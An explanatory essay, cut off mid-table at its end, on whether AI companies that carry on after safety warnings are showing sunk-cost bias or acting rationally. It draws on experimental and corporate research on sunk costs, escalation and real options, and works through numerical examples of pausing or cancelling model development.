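# Sunk-cost bias or rational continuation: why AI developers carry on after warnings

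## What a sunk cost is and when continuing is rational

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has already been spent and cannot be recovered. Economics textbooks teach that sunk costs should not affect a decision, but people let them do so anyway. The problem is pressing for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because they spend heavily on a model before they can know how useful or dangerous it will be. When a company carries on after a safety test goes badly, an outsider may suspect that its managers cannot bear to write the money off. The outsider may be right, but the managers may also expect a rival to build the same model if they stop, in which case they would carry on even if the work so far had cost them nothing.

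Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, illustrate the error with a man who wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for $12 and come along. When a blizzard begins, the winner decides that the game is not worth three hours in the snow, but the friend insists on going so as not to waste the $12. The $12 is gone whether or not the friend goes, and both face the same miserable afternoon. "Only incremental costs should influence decisions", Arkes and Blumer conclude, meaning the costs that a choice will add. Large firms seem to make the same error. Guenzel, in *In Too Deep*, a study of corporate mergers, finds that acquirers hold on longer to businesses that became more expensive because of market swings after the deal was signed.

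*Sunk-cost bias* means giving weight to past spending in a decision when that spending doesn't affect future costs, gains or risks. The philosopher Ryan Doody offers a test for it in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2020). Suppose someone has bought a $100 opera ticket but would now rather stay at home. If they had found the ticket in the street, they would stay at home. If they go because they paid $100, they are honouring a sunk cost. Doody notes that the test works only if everything else stays the same. Someone who still wants to use their $100 ticket but would not pay $1,000 at the door without one shows no bias, because the ticket saves them from paying at the door. Likewise, a company that would never start a $12 billion project may sensibly finish one that needs only $4 billion more. It should be compared with a company that was given the unfinished project and must still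 spend $4 billion to complete it.

*Escalation of commitment* is a wider term for putting more into a course of action after bad news about it. The term covers any motive, so an escalation may be foolish or sensible. Brockner (1992) describes the typical situation, in which people invest money, time or even their identity in the hope of reaching a goal, then learn that things are not going well. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than 35 years of research on the many proposed causes of escalation. According to the online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, these causes include the wish to protect one's image, conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and a lack of other options.

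A *warning* is new evidence that a project is more dangerous or less promising than people thought. OpenAI published one about its own work in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After internal tests of Astra, a model then in development, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules class as critical. The same tests showed large advances in coding. Tests that reveal a danger can therefore also show that the product has improved, which matters for the arithmetic below.

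### The decision rule

A decision-maker free of sunk-cost bias continues if the expected future value of continuing exceeds that of stopping. If *p* is the chance of success, *V* the earnings on success, *C* the cost still to pay and *S* the value of stopping, the company should continue when *p* × *V* − *C* is greater than *S*. Past spending does not enter the comparison. Steele (1996) derives this from the idea of opportunity cost: the cost of an action is what one gives up by taking it, and money already spent is gone whichever option one chooses.

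In an invented example, a company has spent $8 billion on a new model and needs $4 billion more to finish it. The company will earn $10 billion if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the company stops, it spends and earns nothing more. The chance of success is 60% at first, but a warning cuts it to 30%.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 30% |
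| Expected earnings | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Cost still to pay | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Value of continuing | +$2 billion | −$1 billion |
| Final balance if it continues, counting the $8 billion | −$6 billion | −$9 billion |
| Final balance if it stops, counting the $8 billion | −$8 billion | −$8 billion |

The last two rows show why the $8 billion doesn't affect the decision. It lowers both balances by the same amount, so the gap between them is still +$2 billion before the warning and −$1 billion after it. The break-even chance of success is 40% however much the company has already spent. The whole project will lose money, because it will have cost $12 billion to earn at most $10 billion. Yet at a 60% chance of success the company should finish it. A manager who cancels because of the losses so far makes the same error as one who continues in order to recover them.

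Stopping is rarely worth exactly zero, because chips and engineers have other uses. The part of the spending on them that those uses can recover is not sunk. If the company could move them to another project worth $3 billion after costs, it should stop even at 60%, because continuing is worth only $2 billion.

Past spending also complicates the decision because it can be evidence of how hard the job is. A company that has spent $8 billion without finishing may be near the end, or the job may be much bigger than anyone thought. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), the economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue that it is often rational to respond to sunk costs, partly for this reason. In their model, the amount spent is uninformative only if the next round of spending has the same chance of success however much has already been spent. So a manager who argues that the team has come too far to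 stop may be drawing a fair inference about *p*.

Sunk costs can also bias the estimate of success. Arkes and Blumer found that people who had already put money into a project rated its prospects more highly than people who had not. If this bias leads the managers in the example to raise their estimate from 30% to 45%, their calculation gives +$0.5 billion and they continue, believing that they have ignored the $8 billion. A correct calculation from the company's own figures therefore does not prove that the decision was free of bias.

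### Where an AI company can stop

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts, divides the development of such a model into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Further training, called post-training, then shapes its behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate post-training with tests until the results satisfy them. They build the model into a product with filters and other tools, use it inside the company, release it to customers, and continue to monitor and update it.

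A company can stop at almost any of these points. It can decline to start a training run, end one early, block its own staff from using a finished model, or hold back the release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), closed internal access to another model (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026), and delayed parts of Astra's release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). These were pauses, temporary halts that the company can lift. After release, a company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download.

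Whether it is rational to continue after a warning depends partly on when the warning comes. A company that must spend another $4 billion to earn $10 billion needs a 40% chance of success to break even, but only a 10% chance once the remaining cost falls to $1 billion. The closer the model is to release, the worse the news must be before an unbiased company would stop, and an observer could easily mistake this for growing attachment to the project. Many warnings come late because developers cannot test the behaviour of a model that does not yet exist, and tests before release do not reliably predict risk in use. OpenAI closed that internal access because staff had run into kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed.

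Building fast to forestall opposition is older than AI. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear-industry executive who hoped to have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before protesters could challenge a plant's licence, since nobody in their right mind would stop it then. They call this reasoning irrational, and it is if the only reason to finish the plant is the money already spent. But a nearly complete plant costs little to finish, so even a government with no sunk-cost bias might let it go ahead.

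A developer can also carry on with added safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how three leading developers added safeguards to new models when their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. Such safeguards raise *C* in the rule. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

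### Bias, private gain and social harm

People who argue about whether an AI company should have stopped often treat three questions as one: whether the decision was biased, whether it was good for the company or for the manager who made it, and whether it was good for society. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other two.

In the earlier example, continuing was worth +$2 billion to the company before the warning. If finishing the model would also bring $3 billion of expected harm to people who neither own the company nor buy from it, beyond anything they gain and any harm that would happen anyway, then continuing is worth −$1 billion to society as a whole, even though it benefits the company's owners. The company may have made no error in reasoning, in which case teaching its managers about sunk costs would not change its decision.

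Conversely, a chief executive who continues at 60% because she cannot stand to waste the $8 billion is biased, but her choice still earns the company $2 billion. A manager's interest can also differ from the company's. After the warning, the company loses $1 billion by continuing, but the manager who championed the project may lose his job if it ends.

In the base example, the warning lowers the chance of success. Many safety warnings instead raise the estimate of harm to outsiders and leave the product's prospects unchanged, or even improve them, as better coding did for Astra. If the expected harm rises from $3 billion to $6 billion while the chance of success stays at 60%, society's balance falls to −$4 billion and the company's remains at +$2 billion. An unbiased company that considers only its own return would carry on as before, unless lawsuits, regulation, lost customers or its managers'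 conscience made it count some of the harm.

### Reasons that look forward

Several reasons for continuing depend on future consequences rather than past spending. *Switching costs* are future costs that arise only if the company stops, changes course or later restarts, such as paying for idle chips or reassembling a scattered team. *Option value* is the worth of being able to decide later with better information. It may favour one more stage of work over an irreversible cancellation, though it can equally favour a pause. *Competitors* give a company reason to continue when it is in a race, where arriving first brings a large advantage over arriving second, or when it believes that rivals would build the dangerous model anyway. *Reputation* matters because investors, staff or boards may think less of a company or manager that abandons a project.

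Anyone who wants a project halted needs to know which of these is at work. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together, shows how hard that can be. IESE Business School, in *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), lists it among the famous cases of throwing good money after bad. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* reports instead that the British government privately thought the project a commercial disaster and almost cancelled it, but political and legal obstacles kept both countries from pulling out. If that is right, ministers already knew the economic case against continuing, and an easier way out of the agreement would have helped more than economic advice.

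The reasons people give in public don't settle the matter either. In 1981, two American senators defended a waterway project by arguing that stopping would waste the money already spent on it. Arkes and Blumer, who quote them, grant that the senators may have had other motives. A senator with a local interest in the waterway could have made the same argument.

The remedy depends on why the company continues. If managers are biased, a new decision-maker or an outside estimate of the odds may be enough. A company that fears the cost of stopping needs cheaper ways to pause, and one that fears its rivals needs some assurance that they will stop too. Managers who fear for their reputation need a way to cancel a project without disgrace. If the company has judged its own interest correctly and outsiders bear the harm, someone has to change what the company stands to gain or lose.

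## How past spending itself sways decisions

Psychologists have several explanations for why money already spent influences decisions. A manager may want to justify an earlier choice, may hate waste, or may want to finish a project that is nearly done. These explanations have different implications for an AI company. A new chief executive would have no earlier choice to justify, but might still want to finish a half-trained model or avoid wasting the money spent on it.

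### Justification, waste and the urge to finish

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw studied self-justification by having business students invest a company's research money. Some students made the first investment themselves, while others took over after someone else had made it. They then learned how it had turned out and decided how much more to put in. According to Arkes and Blumer, students who felt responsible for a bad investment gave it more new money than students who felt responsible for a good one. They also tended to give it more than students who had inherited a bad one. This pattern fits a desire to prove themselves right better than it fits learning from failure. But students who picked an investment presumably thought it the better prospect, and one bad result need not have changed their minds.

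Arkes and Blumer put more weight on waste. They argue that stopping means admitting the earlier money achieved nothing, and that people will spend more to avoid admitting it. In one of their questionnaires, students imagined they had cooked two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and had to throw one away. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 one. The 21 lost nothing by their choice, but some people evidently feel worse about throwing away the thing that cost them more.

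A dislike of waste can also lead people to turn down a good purchase. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they owned a printing company and had spent $200,000 on new equipment a week earlier. A bankrupt competitor then offered them, for $10,000, a press that worked 50% faster than theirs at about half the cost. Of the students told that the $200,000 had bought delivery trucks, 49 of 64 (77%) took the offer. Of those told that it had bought a new press, only 43 of 81 (53%) did, and some who refused wrote that they already had a good press. An AI company that has just paid for one way of making its models safe might turn down a better one for the same reason.

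Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses, offers a more general explanation. It holds that people measure outcomes from a reference point, and that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer, following the economist Richard Thaler, apply this to someone who still counts money already spent as a loss. Another loss would hurt that person only a little, while a win would bring great relief, so a gamble looks better than it should.

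The company in the earlier example can show how large the distortion might be. It has spent $8 billion, needs $4 billion more, and will earn $10 billion if the project succeeds. Suppose that its manager feels losses in proportion to their square root, so that a loss four times as large hurts only twice as much. If she stops, she has lost $8 billion, which hurts √8, or 2.83. If she continues, she ends up $2 billion down when the project succeeds (√2, or 1.41) and $12 billion down when it fails (√12, or 3.46). She is indifferent when

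*p* × 1.41 + (1 − *p*) × 3.46 = 2.83,

which gives a chance of success of 31%. The correct threshold is 40%. A warning that cut the chance from 60% to 35% should therefore end the project, but this manager would carry on. If she counted only from today, and felt gains in the same way as losses, she would demand a 45% chance and would be slightly too cautious.

The urge to finish is harder to separate from good judgment, because a project near its end is usually cheap to finish. Conlon and Garland, two management researchers, proposed in 1993 that much of what people call a sunk-cost effect is a change of goal: as the end comes closer, finishing the project replaces making a profit. This is hard to test on most real projects, since the money spent and the share of work done rise together. An experimenter can separate them by describing one project that is nearly finished but has cost little,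 and another that is half finished and has cost a lot. Conlon and Garland found that closeness to completion mattered and that the amount spent hardly did, as Boehne and Paese report in *Deciding Whether to Complete or Terminate an Unfinished Project* (2000). Since participants may also assume that a nearly finished project is profitable to finish, Boehne and Paese gave theirs the expected sale price of an imaginary property development, so they could calculate whether finishing it would be.

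Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, found that both bank managers and MBA students were more inclined to continue a project as it neared completion, and found no typical sunk-cost effect in either group. The urge to finish occurred whether or not people had made the first investment themselves, so a need to justify one's own choice cannot be the whole explanation. If the same holds in AI companies, managers are at most risk of bias as a release date approaches, whatever the model has cost. A warning that adds months of safety work might then weaken the urge to finish, because the release is no longer close.

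### A mixed laboratory record

In Arkes and Blumer's best-known experiment, students imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm started selling a faster and far more economical plane of the same kind. Other students faced the same competitor but had spent nothing, and had to decide whether to take up an employee's suggestion to build such a plane. Arkes and Blumer also varied the cost of the suggestion and whether the student or someone else ran the company.

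| Situation | Decision | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Student runs the company, project 90% complete | Spend the last 10% of the funds? | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Student runs the company, nothing spent | Spend $1 million? | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Student runs the company, nothing spent | Spend $10 million? | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Someone else runs it, project 90% complete | Spend the last $1 million? | 37 of 58 (64%) |
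| Someone else runs it, nothing spent | Spend $1 million? | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Students who had spent money also put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among those who had not. The gaps in the table are very large. They persisted when the money belonged to someone else, though students were more willing to continue when they ran the company themselves.

However, the two groups differ in more than past spending. A student whose project is 90% complete can get a $10 million plane for a final $1 million. A student who has spent nothing gets either a $1 million plane for $1 million or a $10 million plane for $10 million. Arkes and Blumer added the $10 million version because students might have thought a $1 million plane would be shoddy, but that version multiplies the future cost by ten. A cleaner test would give the second group the same unfinished plane for nothing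 and ask whether to spend the last $1 million. Finishing may still be a bad idea, because the competitor's plane is better, but the gap between 85% and 17% probably exaggerates the effect of past spending alone.

Another of Arkes and Blumer's experiments has a similar weakness. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 one to Wisconsin, found that both fell on the same weekend, and expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose Michigan, as they would if the larger sunk cost swayed them. But 44 of 86 other students (51%) also chose Michigan when told that they had won a free trip to either destination and so had no sunk cost. Arkes and Blumer wanted to know whether the effect weakens when people have not spent their own money, and they drew no firm conclusion. The students may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

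Arkes and Blumer used real money in their theatre experiment. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater to pay the normal price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. They left out six people who had come as couples and counted the tickets that the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were no longer statistically significant.

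This is the best of their experiments because prices were assigned at random, so people who paid more had no other reason to like the theatre more. Its results are still fragile. Price made no significant difference over the whole season, and the result for the first half rests on one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. People who saved $7 also used as many tickets as people who saved $2, although they had paid $5 less.

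Some later studies have found no sunk-cost effect. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) describes two well-known cases. Friedman and colleagues had people play a computer game in which they paid to sail to each island and to dig for treasure there. Most players ignored what the voyage had cost when they decided whether to keep digging. Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices and found no sign that those who paid more used it more. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral found no standard sunk-cost bias either.

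Past spending can also make people quit too early. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, argues that people set a mental budget for each kind of expense, track their spending against it, and stop once it is gone, even when the next dollar would bring in more than a dollar. Heath found support for this in a laboratory study with real money at stake. An AI company that halts a project after a warning may therefore have stopped for a poor reason if the project had also just run over budget.

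Roth and colleagues combined 100 measurements of the sunk-cost effect from studies that appeared between 1976 and 2013. On average, a larger past cost moved people towards the option they had paid for by 0.50 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a moderate effect. The typical person with a large sunk cost would favour that option more strongly than about 69% of people with a small one or none. Lowering the average to 0.2 would take another 148 results of zero, so unpublished null results are unlikely to explain the effect away.

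The effect varies a great deal around this average. Roth and colleagues separate decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more money into a project. The effect was 0.58 for use and 0.44 for projects, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A past payment's effect on use faded with time, as it did in the second half of the theatre season, but its effect on projects was stronger after a long delay. Familiarity with economics made no reliable difference to either kind of decision.

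The effect seems likely to be strong in a long, expensive AI project, but Roth and colleagues warn that the results for projects may include other influences, and closeness to completion is an obvious candidate. Most of the studies used imaginary decisions, and only three of the project samples consisted of non-students who knew economic decision-making well. The average is therefore weak evidence about experienced executives.

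Wang and Keil (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, combined 20 experiments and found larger effects in information-technology projects than in others. Software projects are probably the closest this research comes to building an AI model. Sleesman and colleagues, who looked at escalation as a whole, treat sunk cost as only one of many factors, so even a solid average effect does not show that sunk costs caused any particular company to carry on.

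### Evidence from companies

The effect of past spending is hard to isolate in real companies because managers who spend more usually have a reason to. Basketball teams, for example, stick with players they picked early in the draft. That may be sunk-cost bias, but a team that picked a player early probably thought highly of him and may be slow to change its mind. Companies are also more likely to sell a business once the chief executive who bought it has left, but the successor may know something new, or the board may have hired her to change direction. Guenzel, who discusses both findings, looked instead for extra spending that nobody had chosen.

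Guenzel studied mergers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. Suppose a buyer signs an agreement to hand over 10 million shares when each is worth $10, so the business costs $100 million. If the stock market rises before the deal closes and lifts the buyer's shares to $11, the same business costs $110 million, although the buyer has learned nothing new about it. In Guenzel's sample, deals closed an average of 105 days after signing, which left plenty of time for the market to move. He counted only the part of each price change that came from unexpected movements of the whole market, because a buyer's shares may also rise on news about the buyer.

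Guenzel matched 279 American acquisitions that the buyer later sold with similar ones that the buyer had kept, and ranked the deals by how much the market had changed their cost. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this ranking added 1.28% of the buyer's market value to the cost and cut the rate at which buyers later sold the business by 8 to 9%. If 50 in 1,000 such businesses would normally be sold in a given year, the number would fall to about 46.

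Guenzel ran two placebo tests to check whether rising markets lead owners to keep a business for reasons other than the higher price they paid. Both tests used market movements that did not change that price. The first used movements just after closing, and the second used mergers in which the buyer promises a fixed dollar amount and adjusts the number of shares to match. If there were other reasons, these movements should also have predicted later sales. They did not, and the estimates pointed slightly the other way. Buyers very rarely withdrew after market rises, so it is also unlikely that the original result arose because only the most enthusiastic buyers completed their deals.

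The effect was strongest while the chief executive who made the purchase was still in office. Among companies that eventually sold the business, the same increase in cost reduced the rate of sale by 13% under that chief executive and by 7% under a successor, and the 7% was at best barely distinguishable from zero. Self-justification would explain this pattern well. A simple dislike of waste explains it less well, because the money was just as wasted after the chief executive left.

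Concern for reputation might also explain Guenzel's result, but only if the chief executive expects the board, or someone else who matters to her, to judge the sale of a more expensive purchase more harshly. She may fear for her job when she sells a business at a loss, but the extra cost came from the stock market, so a board that reasons well would not think less of her judgment because of it. If she does expect harsher judgment, the bias belongs to the people judging her, and she is responding sensibly to it.

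Guenzel tested whether career concerns explain the effect by comparing younger and older chief executives, reasoning that younger ones have more of a career to protect. The effect was no stronger among the younger ones. It was stronger in smaller companies (13.2%) than in larger ones (9.8%), and he considers the chief executives of smaller companies less sophisticated on average. He concludes that managers' own psychology is an important part of the explanation. This is reasonable, but the groups were small, and age is a crude measure of concern for reputation, since a chief executive near retirement may care a great deal about how people will remember her. The study gives good evidence that past costs sway companies, but weaker evidence about why.

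The effect was stronger at companies with easy access to finance, which showed a reduction of about 13%, against 6% for companies short of it, presumably because a company that needs cash cannot afford to hold on to a bad purchase. Well-funded AI companies lack that pressure, and their investors may not apply it either. Guenzel quotes a venture capitalist who told the researcher Guler that "the more money that goes in, we are less likely to walk away". The remark fits sunk-cost bias, although an investor may also put in more money to protect a stake that still has value.

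An 8 or 9% drop in the rate of sale matters to a company, but it would not change most decisions. A sunk-cost bias of that size could decide a close call after a mild warning, but would rarely explain why a company ignored a grave one. However, the extra costs in Guenzel's study were small compared with the value of the companies that bore them. An AI developer may have put a far larger share of its resources into one model, and nobody knows whether the bias grows in proportion.

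### When past costs deserve attention

Some economists and psychologists think the literature is too critical of people who consider past costs. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue that past spending can be evidence of how likely a project is to succeed. This objection does not apply to Guenzel's result, because a general rise in the stock market gives a buyer no information about the business it has agreed to buy. The objection is stronger for AI companies, since developers learn from the work the money pays for. But they mostly learn whether the model will work. Spending $8 billion on a model provides little evidence of whether it is safe, so the objection is weakest after a safety warning.

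Baliga and Ely defend attention to past costs as a substitute for memory. Someone who remembers paying a lot for something but has forgotten why can infer that she once had strong reasons. The inference is fair when the buyer chose the price. In Guenzel's mergers, chance set part of the price, but a chief executive who remembered only the total might still take it as a sign of her earlier enthusiasm. If forgetting were the main reason the price affected decisions, successors should give it more weight than the executives who made the deal, because successors never knew the original reasons. Guenzel's estimates suggest they give it less. A company also has less need than a person to infer its reasons from what it spent, since it can look up why it approved a project. Even a perfect record could not show that those reasons still hold, because they predate the warning.

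A dislike of waste can also help people who give up too easily. Hong and colleagues treat sunk costs as an aid to self-control. A person who knows she will be tempted to skip the gym can pay for a year in advance, and her reluctance to waste the money will get her there when she feels lazy. Researchers are also tempted to quit, and a laboratory that reopened every decision after each disappointing week would finish very little. But this defence applies to temptation, not to new evidence. If the gym member developed chest pains, it would be foolish for her to go just because she had paid.

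Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie start from the fact that people's preferences are often incomplete: they cannot always rank two options or even call them equally good. In such cases nothing about the future settles the choice, and letting a past investment settle it may leave the person no worse off by her own standards. It may even protect her. Suppose a scientist cannot rank her current project against a new one, and switches to the new one. A year later she can return to the old project on slightly worse terms, and cannot rank that against the new one either. If she switches again, she ends up with something clearly worse than what she had at the start. A habit of sticking with what she had begun would have prevented this.

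An AI company may well be in this position after a warning, because there is no agreed way to weigh profit against danger to the public. If its managers cannot say, after careful thought, whether a safer, later model would be better than a riskier one now, continuing with the one they have started is not a reasoning error. This argument does not apply when the warning has made stopping better by their own standards. It is also easy to abuse, since a manager who wants to continue can always say that the two options are too different to compare.

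## Switching costs and the value of keeping options open

Even a company that ignores past spending may have good reason to carry on after a warning, because stopping has its own costs and a little more work may show whether the project is worth finishing. But a manager who wants to continue for worse reasons can also cite these, so it matters how strong they are.

### What it costs to stop

After the warning in the base example, continuing was worth −$1 billion and stopping was worth nothing. Now suppose stopping would cost $1.5 billion in contract penalties and lost staff. The company does better to continue, because it loses $1 billion instead of $1.5 billion. The value of stopping, *S* in the decision rule, has fallen from zero to −$1.5 billion, which lowers the break-even chance of success from 40% to 25%.

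Spending another $4 billion to earn an expected $3 billion makes sense only if stopping would really cost the company more than $1 billion in penalties and lost staff. To an outsider, the decision looks like sunk-cost bias whether or not those costs are real.

*Hysteresis losses in economics* lists severance pay as a cost of leaving a market, and market research, advertising and hiring as costs of entering one. A firm that left and came back might have to pay many of the entry costs again. An AI company has similar costs, but each resembles another cost that should not count when deciding whether to continue.

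| | Future cost of stopping | Lookalike that should not count |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Severance pay, and hiring and training replacements if work resumes | Salaries and training already paid for |
| Computing power | Penalties for cancelling a contract | Rent that the company owes whether or not it trains the model |
| Customers | Profit lost when customers move to a rival during the delay | Money already spent on winning those customers |
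| Investors | New funding that depends on releasing the model | Money that investors have already put in |

Computing power is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose that $1 billion of the $4 billion still to pay is rent on chips, which the company owes even if the chips stand idle. No present choice can avoid this payment, so the company should treat it like money already spent. Continuing and stopping are each worth zero if the company leaves the rent out of both, or −$1 billion if it counts the rent in both, so it has no reason to prefer either. A manager who leaves the rent out of the cost of continuing but adds it to the cost of stopping counts it twice and gives continuing a false advantage of $1 billion. If the company could sublet the chips for $600 million, it should stop.

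A company that loses $1 billion of promised funding loses only what it could have earned with the money beyond the value of the shares it would have given investors in return. Money already spent is sunk for existing investors as well as for the company, so they gain from finishing a project only if its future returns exceed the remaining costs, even if the chief executive says she owes it to them to finish.

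The cost of losing staff and customers depends on how long a company stops work. Few engineers resign over a two-week pause like the one OpenAI made in the summer of 2026, and few customers notice it, but a cancellation may drive away many of both. The cost of cancelling is therefore the wrong figure to use when arguing against a short pause.

Some costs of stopping fall on the founder alone. *When Do Entrepreneurs Exit Failing Ventures?* (Yu, 2025) describes a theory by Gimeno and colleagues in which each owner gives up when performance falls below a personal threshold. Owners who enjoy their independence, or who dread starting again elsewhere, set a lower threshold. That may be reasonable for a sole owner, but other shareholders may not share those feelings.

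The cost of stopping is different again for society. If $1 billion of the $1.5 billion is a penalty paid to a cloud provider, the provider gains that money. If the provider can also rent the chips to someone else, stopping costs the two firms only $500 million combined, while continuing still loses $1 billion. The company therefore loses less by continuing, even though the two firms together would lose less if it stopped, before counting any harm the model might do.

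### Paying to find out

The base example treats the remaining $4 billion as a single payment, but companies usually spend in stages and learn as they go. Suppose that the first $1 billion buys a stage of work that will show for certain whether the project will succeed, and that the company spends the other $3 billion only if the answer is yes. There is a 30% chance that it will go on to earn $10 billion for a further $3 billion, and a 70% chance that it will stop with nothing more to pay. The project is now worth

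0.3 × (10 − 3) − 1 = +$1.1 billion.

The warning and the total cost of finishing are the same as before, yet the value has risen from −$1 billion to +$1.1 billion. The $2.1 billion difference is the option value of the first stage, and it comes entirely from the 70% of cases in which the company saves the last $3 billion. With this option, the company should go ahead at any chance of success above about 14%.

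The answer has to come early enough to save money. If the company had to spend $2.6 billion of the $4 billion before learning anything, the first stage would no longer be worth paying for. The answer also has to be reliable, and the company has to act on it. Suppose half of the projects that will fail get through the first stage. Then the company wastes $3 billion in 35% of cases, an average loss of $1.05 billion, and the value of the plan drops from $1.1 billion to $50 million. The loss is the same whether the test misses those failures or the managers see them and explain them away.

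A manager can always say that one more stage will settle the matter, but this is true only if some result would lead the company to stop. If no result would, the company is in effect committed to spending the full $4 billion, and the project is again worth −$1 billion.

A development stage that settles whether the product will work may still show little about whether it is safe, so completing it may not resolve a safety warning.

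### Why firms put up with losses

Economists have made a similar argument about businesses that are already running. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) starts from the observation that, contrary to the standard theory, firms often operate at a loss for long periods. The price of their product can fall well below the cost of making it without driving them out of business.

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, models a firm that pays one sum to enter a market and another to leave, while the price moves unpredictably. Suppose each unit costs $100 to make, leaving would cost $200 for each unit of yearly output, and the interest rate is 5%. Putting off exit for a year saves the firm $10 in interest per unit, so it would stay until the price fell to $90 even if it expected the price never to change. Because the price may recover, Dixit's firm also stays at some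 prices below $90. Likewise, if entering costs $400 a unit, the yearly interest is $20, and because the price may fall, the firm waits to enter until the price is some way above $120.

Between the two trigger prices, a firm that is in the market stays in and a firm that is outside stays out, although both face the same conditions. Economists call this *hysteresis*. Dixit calculated a wide gap between the triggers even when the costs of entering and leaving were small. He and Robert Pindyck published a book on the approach in 1994. It is now known as real-options theory, because a firm that can act later holds something like a financial option, a right that it need not use.

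In this theory, whether a company should keep a losing product depends largely on how much it would cost to rebuild it later. Suppose an AI company's product loses $1 billion a year. There is a 30% chance that the market will turn within the year and make the product worth $6 billion, and if it does not, the company will close the product. Keeping the product for the year is worth 0.3 × 6 − 1 = $0.8 billion. The company could instead close it now and rebuild it if the market turns. If rebuilding would cost $5 billion, closing now is worth 0.3 × (6 − 5) = $0.3 billion, so the company should keep the product. If rebuilding would cost $1 billion, closing now is worth $1.5 billion, so the company should close it. The two choices are equal when rebuilding costs about $3.3 billion.

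This calculation does not include what the company first paid to build the product. *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit* (O'Brien and Folta, 2009) blurs this point by concluding that attention to sunk costs is "entirely rational" when a firm decides whether to leave an industry. O'Brien and Folta are right that textbooks often ignore the possibility that a firm will want to return. But the firm in their theory cares about what it would have to spend again to do so, and past spending is at most a guide to that amount. If a product cost $8 billion and better methods would now let the company rebuild it for $1 billion, the $8 billion gives it no reason to stay.

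This matters for a half-trained AI model because the company can store it. A pause does not destroy the $8 billion of work, but when the company resumes, it may have to pay again for staff and chips, and it may have fallen behind. O'Brien and Folta argue that firms which compete by innovating lose further if they leave and return, because their rivals have been building up skills in the meantime. In a race, that loss may outweigh anything the company gains by waiting.

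The theory sometimes favours leaving. In the example with cheap rebuilding, the company leaves even though staying would earn it a profit on average. Weeds (1999), in *Reverse Hysteresis*, finds that a firm's best policy for a research project with unpredictable outcomes may be to abandon it quickly as its prospects decline, at times while the firm still expects a profit. The kind of bad news also matters. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* proves that higher sunk costs tend to widen the range of conditions in which a firm does nothing, but that the effect of greater volatility depends on where the uncertainty comes from. When shocks last longer, well-established firms are more likely to leave. A company has more reason to wait out a temporary fall in demand than a defect it does not know how to fix.

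### When the option worth keeping is the option to continue later

The same reasoning can support a pause. Suppose a company has finished a model and would earn $6 billion by releasing it. A warning suggests a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that would do $40 billion of irreversible harm to the public. A pause would cost $1 billion and show whether the flaw exists. The company would then release the model only if it was safe.

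| Choice | Value to the company | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +$6 billion | 6 − 0.1 × 40 = +$2 billion |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, then release if safe | 0.9 × 6 − 1 = +$4.4 billion | +$4.4 billion |

For society, releasing the model at once is better than cancelling it, so someone who compared only those two choices would release it. Pausing is better than either, because it costs $1 billion and avoids a 10% chance of a $34 billion net loss, an expected saving of $3.4 billion. If the company bears none of the harm, it prefers to release at once. It would pause only if it expected to bear more than $16 billion of the $40 billion harm itself.

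O'Brien and Folta name three conditions under which option reasoning is useful: considerable uncertainty, a manager who can still change course later, and a step that is hard to reverse. The arguments for continuing and for pausing both depend on all three, but they differ over which step is hard to reverse. A company may carry on because it fears that it could not rebuild its team or win back its customers after stopping, or pause because it fears causing harm that it could not repair.

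| | Continuing keeps the better option when | Pausing keeps the better option when |
|---|---|---|
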